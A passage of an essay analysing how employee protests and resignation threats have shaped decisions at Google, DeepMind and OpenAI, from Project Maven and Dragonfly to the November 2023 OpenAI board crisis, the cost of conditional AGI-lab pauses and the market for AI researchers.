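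The engineers seem to have won easily, but management probably wanted much the same thing. Google denied helping the government spy on its users, and when The Washington Post reported that October that the National Security Agency was tapping the links between Google's data centres, the company hurried to encrypt them.

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon pilot programme that used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Most staff outside the cloud division heard about it only the following February, and the press reported it in March.

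Staff began a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, with the sentence "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract at once and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. More than 3,100 had signed by April, according to HotHardware's *Google Workers Resign Over Project Maven AI Designed For US Defense Department*, and more than 4,000 by June, which Bloomberg put at about 5% of full-time staff. The letter contained no threat to resign, but the signatories warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, which at least reminded management that people could choose to work elsewhere.

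Google replied that the technology only flagged images for human review and was meant to save lives. It also said it was supplying open-source software, which the military could keep using without Google's help. If that was true, staff could end Google's part in Maven but could do little to delay the project itself.

By the middle of May about a dozen employees were resigning. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) described these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. The employees had not offered to stay in return for a concession. Many explained their reasons in a document that circulated inside the company, and several spoke to Gizmodo. One could no longer recommend Google to anyone and so saw no good reason to stay. Management had conceded nothing by then, and Google was still a leading contender for JEDI, a much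 larger Pentagon cloud contract.

Earlier in 2018, a smaller group of nine influential engineers in the cloud division had got further by refusing to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Government agencies often want this for sensitive data, and Amazon and Microsoft already had the certificates for such work, while Google did not. After hearing the engineers' objections, Hölzle said the feature would be postponed, according to one person familiar with the events. Another said the engineers had only reduced its scope.

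The nine engineers' advantage was their standing among colleagues, who admired them and called them the "Group of Nine". Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the refusal helped set off the wider protests. An executive who overruled the nine would have risked a quarrel with many more people. Scarce skills do not explain their leverage well, since Bloomberg pointed out that the feature was not very difficult to build and that Google could easily have found other engineers. American law would probably also have let the company fire the nine for refusing part of their job.

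On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the following year. She reportedly said that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The contract was small relative to the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $111 billion in 2017. Greene had told staff that the deal was worth $9 million, and later reports put it at $15 million, with the potential to grow to $250 million a year. Those last two figures are roughly 0.014% and less than 0.25% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue.

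Executives had worried about publicity from the start. The New York Times reported that Fei-Fei Li, then a senior AI scientist at Google Cloud, had urged colleagues in September 2017 to keep any mention of AI out of the announcement because it would be "red meat to the media". After the decision, Greene admitted to staff that her $9 million figure had been wrong. She said she had not corrected it sooner because the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle".

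In October Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, which was worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new ethical principles, and that it lacked government certification for parts of the contract. The engineers who refused to build the air gap may have contributed to the lack of certification. But Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft in the bidding, and it is easier to give up a contract that a competitor will probably win.

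### What became of the weapons pledge

The signatories had also asked for a policy, and on 7 June 2018 Pichai published Google's AI Principles. In them the company promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and not to build surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. These commitments were narrower than the staff's request that Google stay out of "the business of war".

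The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. Google kept selling to the armed forces, and in December 2022 the Pentagon chose it, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Google's principles did not rule out general computing services, so it could do this without breaking them.

Management also became less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 some employees occupied their managers' offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that Google and Amazon have with the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, and kept the contract. It had laid off about 12,000 staff the year before, so it was probably much less worried than in 2018 about a few more departures. The two protests are not quite comparable, since the 2018 protest was a signed letter.

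On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI principles that no longer listed the applications it would avoid. James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supported national security, among other goals. The weapons pledge had lasted six years and eight months, and Google could withdraw it without anyone's agreement because it had made the pledge alone.

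That December the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as its first model. In their 2026 union drive, DeepMind's London staff sought an end to military use of Google's AI, which would go well beyond anything the company promised in 2018.

### Project Dragonfly and the strike fund

In August 2018, two months after Google gave way on Maven, The Intercept reported that a small team at the company was secretly building a censored search engine for China, called Dragonfly. Google had run a censored search engine there from 2006 until 2010, when it stopped censoring results. About 1,400 employees signed a letter about Dragonfly. They wanted independent ombudspeople, a say in ethical reviews and enough information to decide whether to do the work they were given, but they did not ask Pichai to cancel the project. Two employees who circulated the letter wrote, in a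 passage Belfield quotes, that fighting each dubious project separately "amounts to unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned at the end of August. He told The Intercept that he was one of about five people to leave over Dragonfly, and he later wrote to American senators about it. In October Pichai called the project an exploration and said that it was "very early" and that Google did not know whether it would or could launch in China. The Register (2018) reported that people working on it said managers had pressed them to have it ready for early 2019.

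In late November a group of employees published an open letter demanding that Google drop Dragonfly, and after a few days it had more than 600 signatures (*More Than 600 Google Employees Are Demanding an End to Project Dragonfly*, 2018). The Intercept then reported that managers had kept the company's privacy and security reviewers away from much of the project. Google answered that "privacy reviews are non-negotiable and we never short-circuit the process" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Some Google staff members collect money for strike fund*).

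Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer, responded by proposing something close to an organised threat to leave. In a Twitter post reproduced in Viewsify's *Google employees raise more than $100,000 in pledges for strike fund* (2018), she asked colleagues what they would do "if the red line were crossed". Her red line was an executive overruling the privacy and security reviewers, or anyone forcing them to approve a launch. She suggested planning a strike fund and a "mass resignation mutual support fund", which would especially help colleagues on H-1B visas, and offered to match the first $100,000.

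Colleagues pledged that much within about three hours. *Momentum for Google employee strike builds as reports surface* (2018) gives an early count of $115,000 from 19 current and two former employees, or about $5,500 each. The total, apparently including Fong-Jones's own contribution, was about $250,000 by early December, when *Meet the Google engineer getting its workers ready to strike* (2018) appeared. Fong-Jones had also pledged to quit on 1 February unless the company significantly changed its policies, and she said quitting would cost her half a million dollars in stock options.

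Fong-Jones had a red line, a date for her own departure, a large sum that she was visibly willing to lose, and money for colleagues who could not afford to follow her. Her matching offer worked like a conditional pledge, since she would pay only if others did. But the others were promising money, and nobody else had publicly promised to leave. The pledges of money were not binding either, according to *Google employees are so angry about how Google handled plans* (2018). *Google employees pledge $200K to engineers to go on strike* (2018) notes that the organisers were still asking lawyers how to pay the money out. At $10,000 a month each, $250,000 would have supported 25 people for one month. Management knew of one engineer who would leave and about twenty who would help to pay for a strike, at a company with more than 90,000 employees.

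Pichai told Congress on 11 December that Google had no plans to launch a search engine in China at that time. A few days later, The Intercept reported that members of the privacy team had been furious to learn that Dragonfly's engineers were using search records from a Chinese website Google owned. After the team members complained, the engineers lost access to the data, and most of the work stopped. In July 2019 a Google vice-president told a Senate committee that the company had ended Dragonfly, and Google has not launched a Chinese search engine since.

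The strike fund probably contributed little to this. The privacy team's complaint seems to have done more, since it cut off data the project needed. Staff had the most influence where the work depended on their approval, as it had on the attorney general's signature in 2004. Google also faced outside pressure. Vice-President Mike Pence had publicly called in October for it to drop Dragonfly, human-rights groups were campaigning against the project, and members of Congress from both parties were asking questions.

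Fong-Jones left Google early in 2019. She and the labour group Coworker.org later set up a Solidarity Fund for technology workers, which by 2022 had raised nearly $550,000 and paid $140,000 to 56 people (Fortune, 2022). The average payment was $2,500, less than a week's pay for someone earning Google's median of about $200,000. Payments of that size help people through an emergency, but they would not make many engineers more willing to resign.

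### The walkout of November 2018

The largest protest at Google was about sexual misconduct, not AI. On 25 October 2018 The New York Times reported that the company had given Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, a $90 million exit package after finding a claim of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin denied the allegation. A week later about 20,000 employees and contractors around the world walked out. According to Michigan Public (2021), staff had been reluctant for years to criticise Google in public, and many began to do so then.

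The organisers made five demands:

- an end to forced arbitration, which required employees to settle harassment and discrimination claims privately instead of in court
- a commitment to end inequality in pay and opportunity
- a public report on sexual harassment at the company
- a clear and uniform process for reporting misconduct
- a chief diversity officer who reported directly to the chief executive, and an employee representative on the board

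The Google employees who joined the 2018 walkout did not threaten to resign. Within a week Pichai apologised, made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, and promised more detailed reports and a better complaints process. Some employees kept campaigning, and in February 2019 Google ended forced arbitration for all disputes with its own employees. Contractors had also joined the walkout, but those employed by staffing agencies did not automatically benefit from the change. Google never met the organisers' demand for an employee representative on the board.

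Ending forced arbitration was a real and lasting concession, but Google gave up little by making it, and other companies were making similar changes. Microsoft had ended forced arbitration of harassment claims a year earlier, and Facebook did so the day after Pichai's announcement. In 2022, Congress made such clauses unenforceable for sexual harassment and assault claims. Google refused to give staff a seat on the board, which would have given them a lasting say in decisions.

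In April 2019 two of the walkout's organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, told colleagues that managers were retaliating against them. Whittaker, who had also helped lead the protest over Maven, said she had been told to give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Stapleton, who worked at YouTube, said her manager had told her she would lose half of her team. Google denied retaliating and said that reorganisations were routine. Both women had left by the end of July, so the protest movement lost two of its most experienced organisers within nine months of the walkout.

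### Timnit Gebru

In December 2020 Google turned an employee's threat to leave against her. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its research team on the ethics of AI, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru replied that she would work out a date for her departure unless Google met certain conditions, including explaining who had reviewed the paper and why they objected.

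Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation, effective immediately. It also cited an email to a group of colleagues in which she had criticised the company's diversity work. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant recent work and had been submitted too late for proper review. Members of her team disputed his account of the review process.

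Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outsiders signed a petition calling on managers to explain the decision and on Google to commit to academic freedom. Gebru's team separately asked the company to offer her a more senior job. Pichai apologised that her departure had led some staff to question their place at Google and promised a review. In February 2021 Google announced changes to how it handled sensitive departures and tied senior managers' performance reviews partly to diversity goals. It did not rehire Gebru. On the same day, it fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with her, for moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her own messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

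At least two engineers resigned over Gebru's treatment, and her former manager, Samy Bengio, left that spring. In May, Google said it would double the size of its AI ethics group, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Google had lost the group's two leaders only a few months earlier, so it probably did not think their departure had hurt it much.

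Gebru's conditions gave her leverage only if her managers wanted her to stay, and they evidently preferred her to go. By saying she would leave if the conditions weren't met, she also let them present a dismissal as her own choice. If fifty colleagues had threatened to leave on the same conditions, Google could not so easily have accepted one resignation and carried on. Her colleagues organised only after she had gone, when they needed Google to reverse a decision it had already announced and defended.

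In January 2021 a few hundred employees announced the Alphabet Workers Union, whose organisers told Michigan Public that people needed a way to speak out without fear of reprisal. The union was open to contractors. It did not seek official recognition, so it could campaign but could not make Google bargain.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders had their best chance to set terms before they sold the company. When Google bought the small London research firm in 2014, it promised to create an ethics board to oversee the technology, and it reportedly agreed that nobody would use DeepMind's work for military purposes or surveillance. Facebook had also been interested in buying DeepMind, so Hassabis and his co-founders could have gone elsewhere.

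After selling DeepMind to Google, its founders spent years negotiating for more independence. They argued that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. One of their proposals was a legal structure like that of a non-profit. In *Supremacy* (2024), the journalist Parmy Olson describes their plan to turn DeepMind into what they called a "global interest company".

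Google called off the talks in April 2021. It told DeepMind that such a structure made no sense given how much it had spent on the company, according to Olson's reporting in the Wall Street Journal, summarised in TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. The founders had wanted outsiders to oversee Google's use of their technology, but he said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

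The founders could have threatened to start again elsewhere with their best researchers, but Google would have kept the software and patents, and the founders would have needed a very rich backer. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. That was an extraordinary sum for an AI lab at the time, but it would have covered DeepMind's losses for only about 18 months. The threat was somewhat plausible because OpenAI had found that much money, but leaving would have meant giving up most of what a founder needed to build very powerful AI.

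DeepMind said in 2021 that it still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. In April 2023, Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research group, to avoid falling behind competitors (Alba and Love, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, 2023). Demis Hassabis led the merged unit, so he gained influence over Google's AI as DeepMind stopped being a separate unit. When he stepped aside in August 2026, Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, in charge (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

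By then Google had also dropped its promise about military use. Hassabis co-wrote the 2025 post explaining Google's new principles. He may sincerely have changed his mind about national security, and he had more say over Google's AI than almost anyone. The original promise had depended on the founders being able to sell to another buyer, and after the sale they had no comparable way to make Google keep it.

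### Departures or publicity?

Google conceded when the demand required it to give up little. Maven was a tiny contract, and forced arbitration was falling out of favor. Dragonfly might have become a large business, but Google could not be sure that the Chinese government would ever allow it. The company refused to give staff a board seat, reinstate Gebru or grant DeepMind independence, all of which would have limited its managers' control. In the inequality set out earlier, D was small in the cases that staff won, so even a slight fear of losses would have been enough to make Google concede.

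Those losses could have come from people leaving or from bad publicity, and for Maven the evidence points to publicity. Only about a dozen people resigned, while more than 4,000 signed the letter and stayed, and Greene's and Li's remarks were about the backlash and the press. The walkout also won its main demand, although nobody threatened to leave.

But executives may have been worried about more than the dozen people who had already left. Staff had warned Pichai that Maven would make it harder to recruit, and AI researchers were among the people Google most wanted to hire. Google also postponed the air gap before the wider protest, when the public knew nothing about the dispute, so executives must have been worried at least partly about their own staff.

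Google has never published figures that might help separate the effect of the resignations from that of the publicity, such as how many recruits turned down jobs in the spring of 2018 or how many engineers told their managers they were thinking of leaving. Even those figures would not fully separate the two, because the people who resigned over Maven talked to Gizmodo, and the resulting publicity could have put off recruits. Resignations that nobody outside Google heard about might have done the company far less harm.

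The known cases are also not a fair sample of staff pressure. If engineers privately threatened to resign over a project, then backed down when management refused their demands, neither side would have had much reason to tell a journalist. The 2013 threat, which ended with management siding with the engineers, is public only because a former executive described it to Bloomberg five years later.

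## OpenAI in November 2023: a threat that worked, and against whom

Google's staff won their concessions without a mass threat to leave. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and their dismissed chief executive returned less than two days later.

The employees directed their threat at OpenAI's board. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money. The non-profit's directors controlled the commercial arm, and the independent directors held no shares in it, so they were free to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

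### Friday to Tuesday

At noon San Francisco time on Friday 17 November, the directors told Sam Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors removed Greg Brockman as chairman of the board but wanted him to stay on as president.

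Four directors made the decision. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The board had not consulted Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Brockman quit within hours. That evening SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report of three more departures: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating the risks of AI; and Szymon Sidor, a researcher there for seven years. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. GeekWire found his email among the court filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit against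 OpenAI and Altman.

On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff, with the papers ready to file on Monday morning. Sutskever later testified that OpenAI's directors were meanwhile discussing a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI, and that the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He remembered Toner as the director most supportive of the merger, which Toner disputed, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

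On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

In a letter written by Monday morning, the staff told the directors that the way they had removed Altman and Brockman had jeopardised the company's work, and that the board had never given evidence for its allegations. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes from the letter, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees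 may quit unless the board leaves* prints it in full.

Neowin counted nearly 500 signatures and FOX Business more than 500. The number had reached about 650 when Lilian Weng, an OpenAI employee, posted it online, and The Decoder (2023) later updated its count to 730. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

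Sutskever was among those threatening to quit unless the board resigned, although he still sat on it. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he deeply regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

The other three held out until Tuesday, when the two sides settled on a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair it, with former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo as the other members. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither got his board seat back, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events behind his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The staff had demanded that every director resign, so they made a small concession in accepting D'Angelo. A week later Taylor (2023) wrote that the board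 would concentrate on stabilising the company, recruiting more directors and improving governance.

### What the directors objected to

The board did not mention a dispute about safety in its announcement. Shear, who had asked about the reasons before taking the job, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

Toner gave her first long account six months later. She accused Altman of repeated dishonesty and said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026, she testified about a "pattern of behavior" and named no single cause (Fortune, 2026).

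Sutskever's evidence fits hers. Lawyers in the case deposed him in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports similar testimony from the trial.

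Safety was one of the subjects on which the directors thought Altman had misled people. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, gives an example from the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious changes to GPT-4, which OpenAI was about to release. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Sutskever's memo made a similar accusation about a safety review of a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, though he admitted in 2025 that he knew of that episode only second-hand.

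The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary of the firm's findings that OpenAI released in March 2024, the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI wrote the summary, and Altman rejoined the board the same day, but it agrees with what Toner and Sutskever have said under oath. The dispute still bore on safety, because directors can't do much to oversee safety reviews if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about those reviews.

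### Why the directors had reason to believe it

If the directors refused to give in, they risked losing the whole company. A lab might work around forty resignations, but nobody could have run OpenAI with the 23 people who had not signed. The directors therefore had reason to give in even if they were quite doubtful that the signatories would leave. If only a fifth had followed through, about 150 people would have left, probably including many of the senior researchers. Pachocki's resignation on Friday had already shown that some of the most important staff would leave without waiting for an offer or a letter.

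The staff also had other jobs available. Court filings show that Microsoft had prepared seriously to keep its promise of jobs for all 770. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that the company estimated the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and replace the shares they would forfeit. That averages about $32 million per employee, although the founders and early recruits would have received far more than most. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes bids from other companies, including Salesforce.

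Signing in public made it awkward to back out. Reporters could name Murati and Sutskever among the signatories, and The Guardian described employees posting "OpenAI is nothing without its people" en masse. Each signature also made it safer for the next person to sign. Employees usually fear that their managers will punish them for such a letter, but here the managers were signing it too.

The deadline was the weakest part of the threat. The Finnish nurses gave formal notice and named a day, whereas OpenAI's staff wrote that they "may" leave and then only that they would do so imminently. But the company was losing value by the hour, so the directors could see without a date that they had days rather than months. Nadella testified that he feared employees would leave en masse and that he was trying to reassure Microsoft's customers about continuity, according to Courthouse News.

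OpenAI had also been about to let employees sell some of their shares, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) called the sale as good as dead without Altman. Unvested shares normally weaken a resignation threat because employees who leave forfeit them while those who stay keep them, but at OpenAI this difference nearly disappeared. For example, an employee with $2 million in unvested shares would lose that amount if she left alone. If 700 colleagues were leaving too, her shares would soon be worth very little even if she stayed, so joining them would cost her almost nothing.

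Safety staff would not have this advantage in a dispute about a dangerous model. If they threatened to leave and the lab released the model anyway, the lab's shares would probably keep their value or rise, so each of them would still stand to lose a lot of money by leaving.

The independent directors had no shares, so the staff could only influence them by endangering OpenAI's mission, and even that might not work. Executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that it would be consistent. The staff quoted the remark in their letter as proof that the directors were unfit. But Toner's point follows from OpenAI's structure, because if a non-profit exists to make AGI go well, its own company could in some circumstances do more harm than good. Sutskever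 agreed that he could imagine extreme cases of this, though he thought November 2023 was definitely not one.

Microsoft's offer made Toner's position much harder to defend in practice. The staff would have kept building the same kind of systems together, for a company that already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and no non-profit board above it. The directors were going to lose control of the work either way, and by settling they at least got an investigation and kept one of them on the board.

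### Bluff and pressure

Two weeks after Altman's return, employees told Business Insider that few of them had wanted to work at Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee, still in touch with the staff, who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* reports that a current employee considered Microsoft the slowest of the big companies. Microsoft had made only a verbal promise to match employees' pay, and one person doubted it would ever replace their shares. Some employees said they had felt pressured to sign the letter.

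These accounts come from a handful of anonymous people who spoke after they had won, when it was safe to admit to a bluff, and nobody counted how many employees had felt pressure. The accounts are still plausible. The letter refers to the Microsoft subsidiary, which Nadella announced late on Sunday, and about 500 people had signed by the time the press reported the letter on Monday. People usually take longer than a night to decide to leave a job that pays $300,000 a year plus shares, and an employee who saw nearly all her colleagues' names on the list would have found it hard to leave hers off.

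Microsoft was also reluctant to hire the staff. Nadella described hiring them as the better of two bad choices, the worse being that they all went to a competitor. Sohail adds that hundreds of Microsoft employees were furious about the promise, in a year when the company had laid off more than 10,000 people. Both the staff and Microsoft hoped the directors would make the move unnecessary.

Far fewer than 747 people would therefore probably have ended up at Microsoft, but the rest would not necessarily have stayed at OpenAI under Shear. Those who disliked Microsoft could have joined another company or started their own, and many would have waited to see what their teams did. People who signed because their colleagues did might well have left for the same reason.

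Sutskever took the threat seriously enough to change sides. He testified in 2026 that the company would have been destroyed if he hadn't, and called his reversal a "Hail Mary", the Observer reported. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about losing Altman. Having misjudged the staff so badly on Friday, the board had little basis for treating their threat as a bluff on Monday.

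### Mission or money

The case that the staff defended OpenAI's mission starts with the directors' conduct. They dismissed a popular chief executive with one sentence of explanation and gave employees no evidence in the following days. Nadella testified that he never got clarity either, and called the affair "amateur city" (WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*). Sutskever now says the process was rushed, the board was inexperienced and its legal advice was not very good. Many of his screenshots came from Murati, and he did not check her accounts with the other people involved. Employees who cared about the mission could reasonably refuse to trust it to directors who worked like this, and OpenAI could not pursue its mission without staff.

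The opposite reading is that money and loyalty overrode a board whose purpose was to check the company. One employee told Business Insider that "Sam Altman is not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) reports that some staff had seen Altman's commercial push as a betrayal of the mission before he was dismissed. Yet almost everyone signed the letter. In the week of his return, Fortune (2023) wrote that each employee would have to ask whether they supported the original mission or what Altman had called "a lot of people getting rich".

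Many employees surely had both motives. Their complaint about the process is well supported by what has come out since, but their demands fit that complaint less well. People who objected mainly to a lack of evidence could have asked the directors to publish it, or to suspend the decision while outsiders investigated. Instead, the staff demanded that Altman return first, and the investigation came afterwards, under a new board whose members he had helped to choose. Money is also the simplest explanation for support as high as 97%, since a dispute about a mission rarely unites researchers, lawyers and sales staff, while a collapse in the company's share price would have hurt them all.

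Whatever their reasons for threatening to resign, the staff showed that a board's legal power over a lab depends on their consent. OpenAI's rules entitled the directors to dismiss Altman, but they lost because they could not make the staff work for his successor. The staff's power was close to the veto Belfield claimed for AI researchers, but they used it to protect the company's leadership from the board, the only body that could overrule it.

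Altman gained the most from the threat, and Microsoft gained too. In text messages that Tuesday, Altman asked Nadella and his colleagues about possible directors, and Nadella testified that they had discussed 14 names. He objected to Diane Greene, who had announced the end of the Maven contract as head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors (GeekWire). Nadella described his objections as suggestions that OpenAI's board could have ignored, but neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board. The staff who had threatened to resign got no seat on the new board and no say in its decisions.

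Most safety staff must also have been on the winning side, since only 23 names were missing. Sutskever co-led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. By May 2024 he had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. A group can share in the success of a threat made by nearly everyone, but it can't repeat that threat alone over something most of its colleagues don't care about.

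November 2023 is therefore a poor precedent for a threat over safety. The staff had the support of the company's executives, investors and largest business partner, and they wanted the company to go back to what it had been doing the week before. Safety staff who demanded a pause would probably lack those allies, and they would be asking for a change that lowered the value of everyone's shares.

### A threat that deters a pause

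Capabilities staff could also use the threat to stop a lab from being more careful. The LessWrong post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* describes how this could happen even if nobody wrote a letter. It discusses conditional pauses, in which a lab stops developing more capable models once its models reach some level of danger.

A pause would do the most harm to the people who train the most advanced models. They would lose the work they came to do, and some might lose their jobs. They tend to have the highest status and longest service in the lab, so many colleagues could leave with them, and they know things that a competitor would value. Since November 2023 they have also known that a mass threat to leave can succeed. The post's author would not have been surprised if a sudden pause had caused a backlash as large as the one over Altman's firing.

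An executive who expects to steadily lose staff to other labs during a pause has a strong reason never to pause. Those departures could also make everyone less safe by helping other developers reach the dangerous stage sooner, including some that might not stop there.

Capabilities staff could have much more leverage than safety staff. Suppose a lab has 300 capabilities researchers and 60 safety researchers. If one in five capabilities researchers would leave over a pause, the lab would lose 60 people by pausing, as many as if every safety researcher resigned over its refusal to pause. The lab's revenue probably depends more on the 60 who train its models. Unlike safety staff who distrust every lab, capabilities staff can also threaten to join a rival.

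Most of the post's remedies are meant to make a pause less unpleasant. A lab could warn its staff early, perhaps by running an internal prediction market on whether a pause was coming. It could keep a current plan for moving people to other work, or offer long paid leave. It could encourage a culture that honours small sacrifices for safety, and agree in advance with other labs that all would pause. One reader added that labs should pay people mainly in money that would hold its value during a pause, instead of in claims on future profits. Another suggested buying back the shares employees already held, which would cost labs far more at today's share prices.

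Other readers doubted parts of the argument. One pointed out that software companies move people between very different teams all the time, and that staff who run the servers or clean the data would hardly notice a pause. This reader thought only a fairly small number of researchers would need new projects, and that good ones probably already have ideas for safety work. Another thought the remedies would fail because a lab that paid its researchers not to advance capabilities would be spending its savings while newcomers elsewhere learned the same skills. The author admitted knowing almost nothing about how labs are governed internally, and assumed that labs had no real plans for a pause. A reader noted that Anthropic's safety policy at the time did include a promise to prepare for one.

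The comparison with the revolt over Altman probably overstates how many staff would leave over a pause. A chief executive who announced a pause would be the one asking staff to stay, and the petition of July 2026 suggests that some of them would agree with the decision. But a lab could regret a pause after losing far fewer than 97% of its staff. Losing thirty of the people who know how to train its next model might be enough, and an executive could worry about that even if none of them threatened to leave.

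A researcher could also sign that petition and still leave a lab that paused alone. She might want every developer to slow down together but see no point in sitting idle while a competitor finishes the same model. If the leading labs all paused at once, she would have far fewer places to go, and fear of losing her would no longer be a reason for them to keep training. Developers outside the agreement would still want to hire her.

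## What departures cost an AI lab

An executive weighing a resignation threat has to guess how much the lab would lose if the group left. No lab has published an estimate, but there is some indication of the loss in what labs bid for researchers and in the experience of several companies that have already lost a large share of their most important staff.

### What labs pay to hire and keep researchers

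In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began personally contacting researchers to recruit them for a new lab. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose co-founder Alexandr Wang joined Meta to run the lab. Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's AI models, accepted an offer from Meta of more than $200 million over several years, according to 이 in *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*. Altman claimed that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's side called this exaggerated, and Lucas Beyer, who moved to Meta from OpenAI, said he had not received one.

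Meta hired eight OpenAI researchers within two weeks, according to *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff he felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. He and Altman talked day and night to employees who had offers, and OpenAI began to revise its pay. That August, The Verge reported, the company gave about 1,000 employees special awards of hundreds of thousands to several million dollars, spread over two years. Some safety staff were reportedly eligible.

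A lab that pays someone $5 million to stay presumably expects to lose at least that much if she leaves. A lab that declines to match an offer probably expects to lose less than the offer. Apple let Pang go, so it may have valued him at under $200 million. It may also have feared that matching the offer would anger other employees, since it was far more than any Apple executive except Tim Cook earned. This evidence suggests that losing one of the most sought-after researchers costs a lab between several million dollars and a few hundred million.

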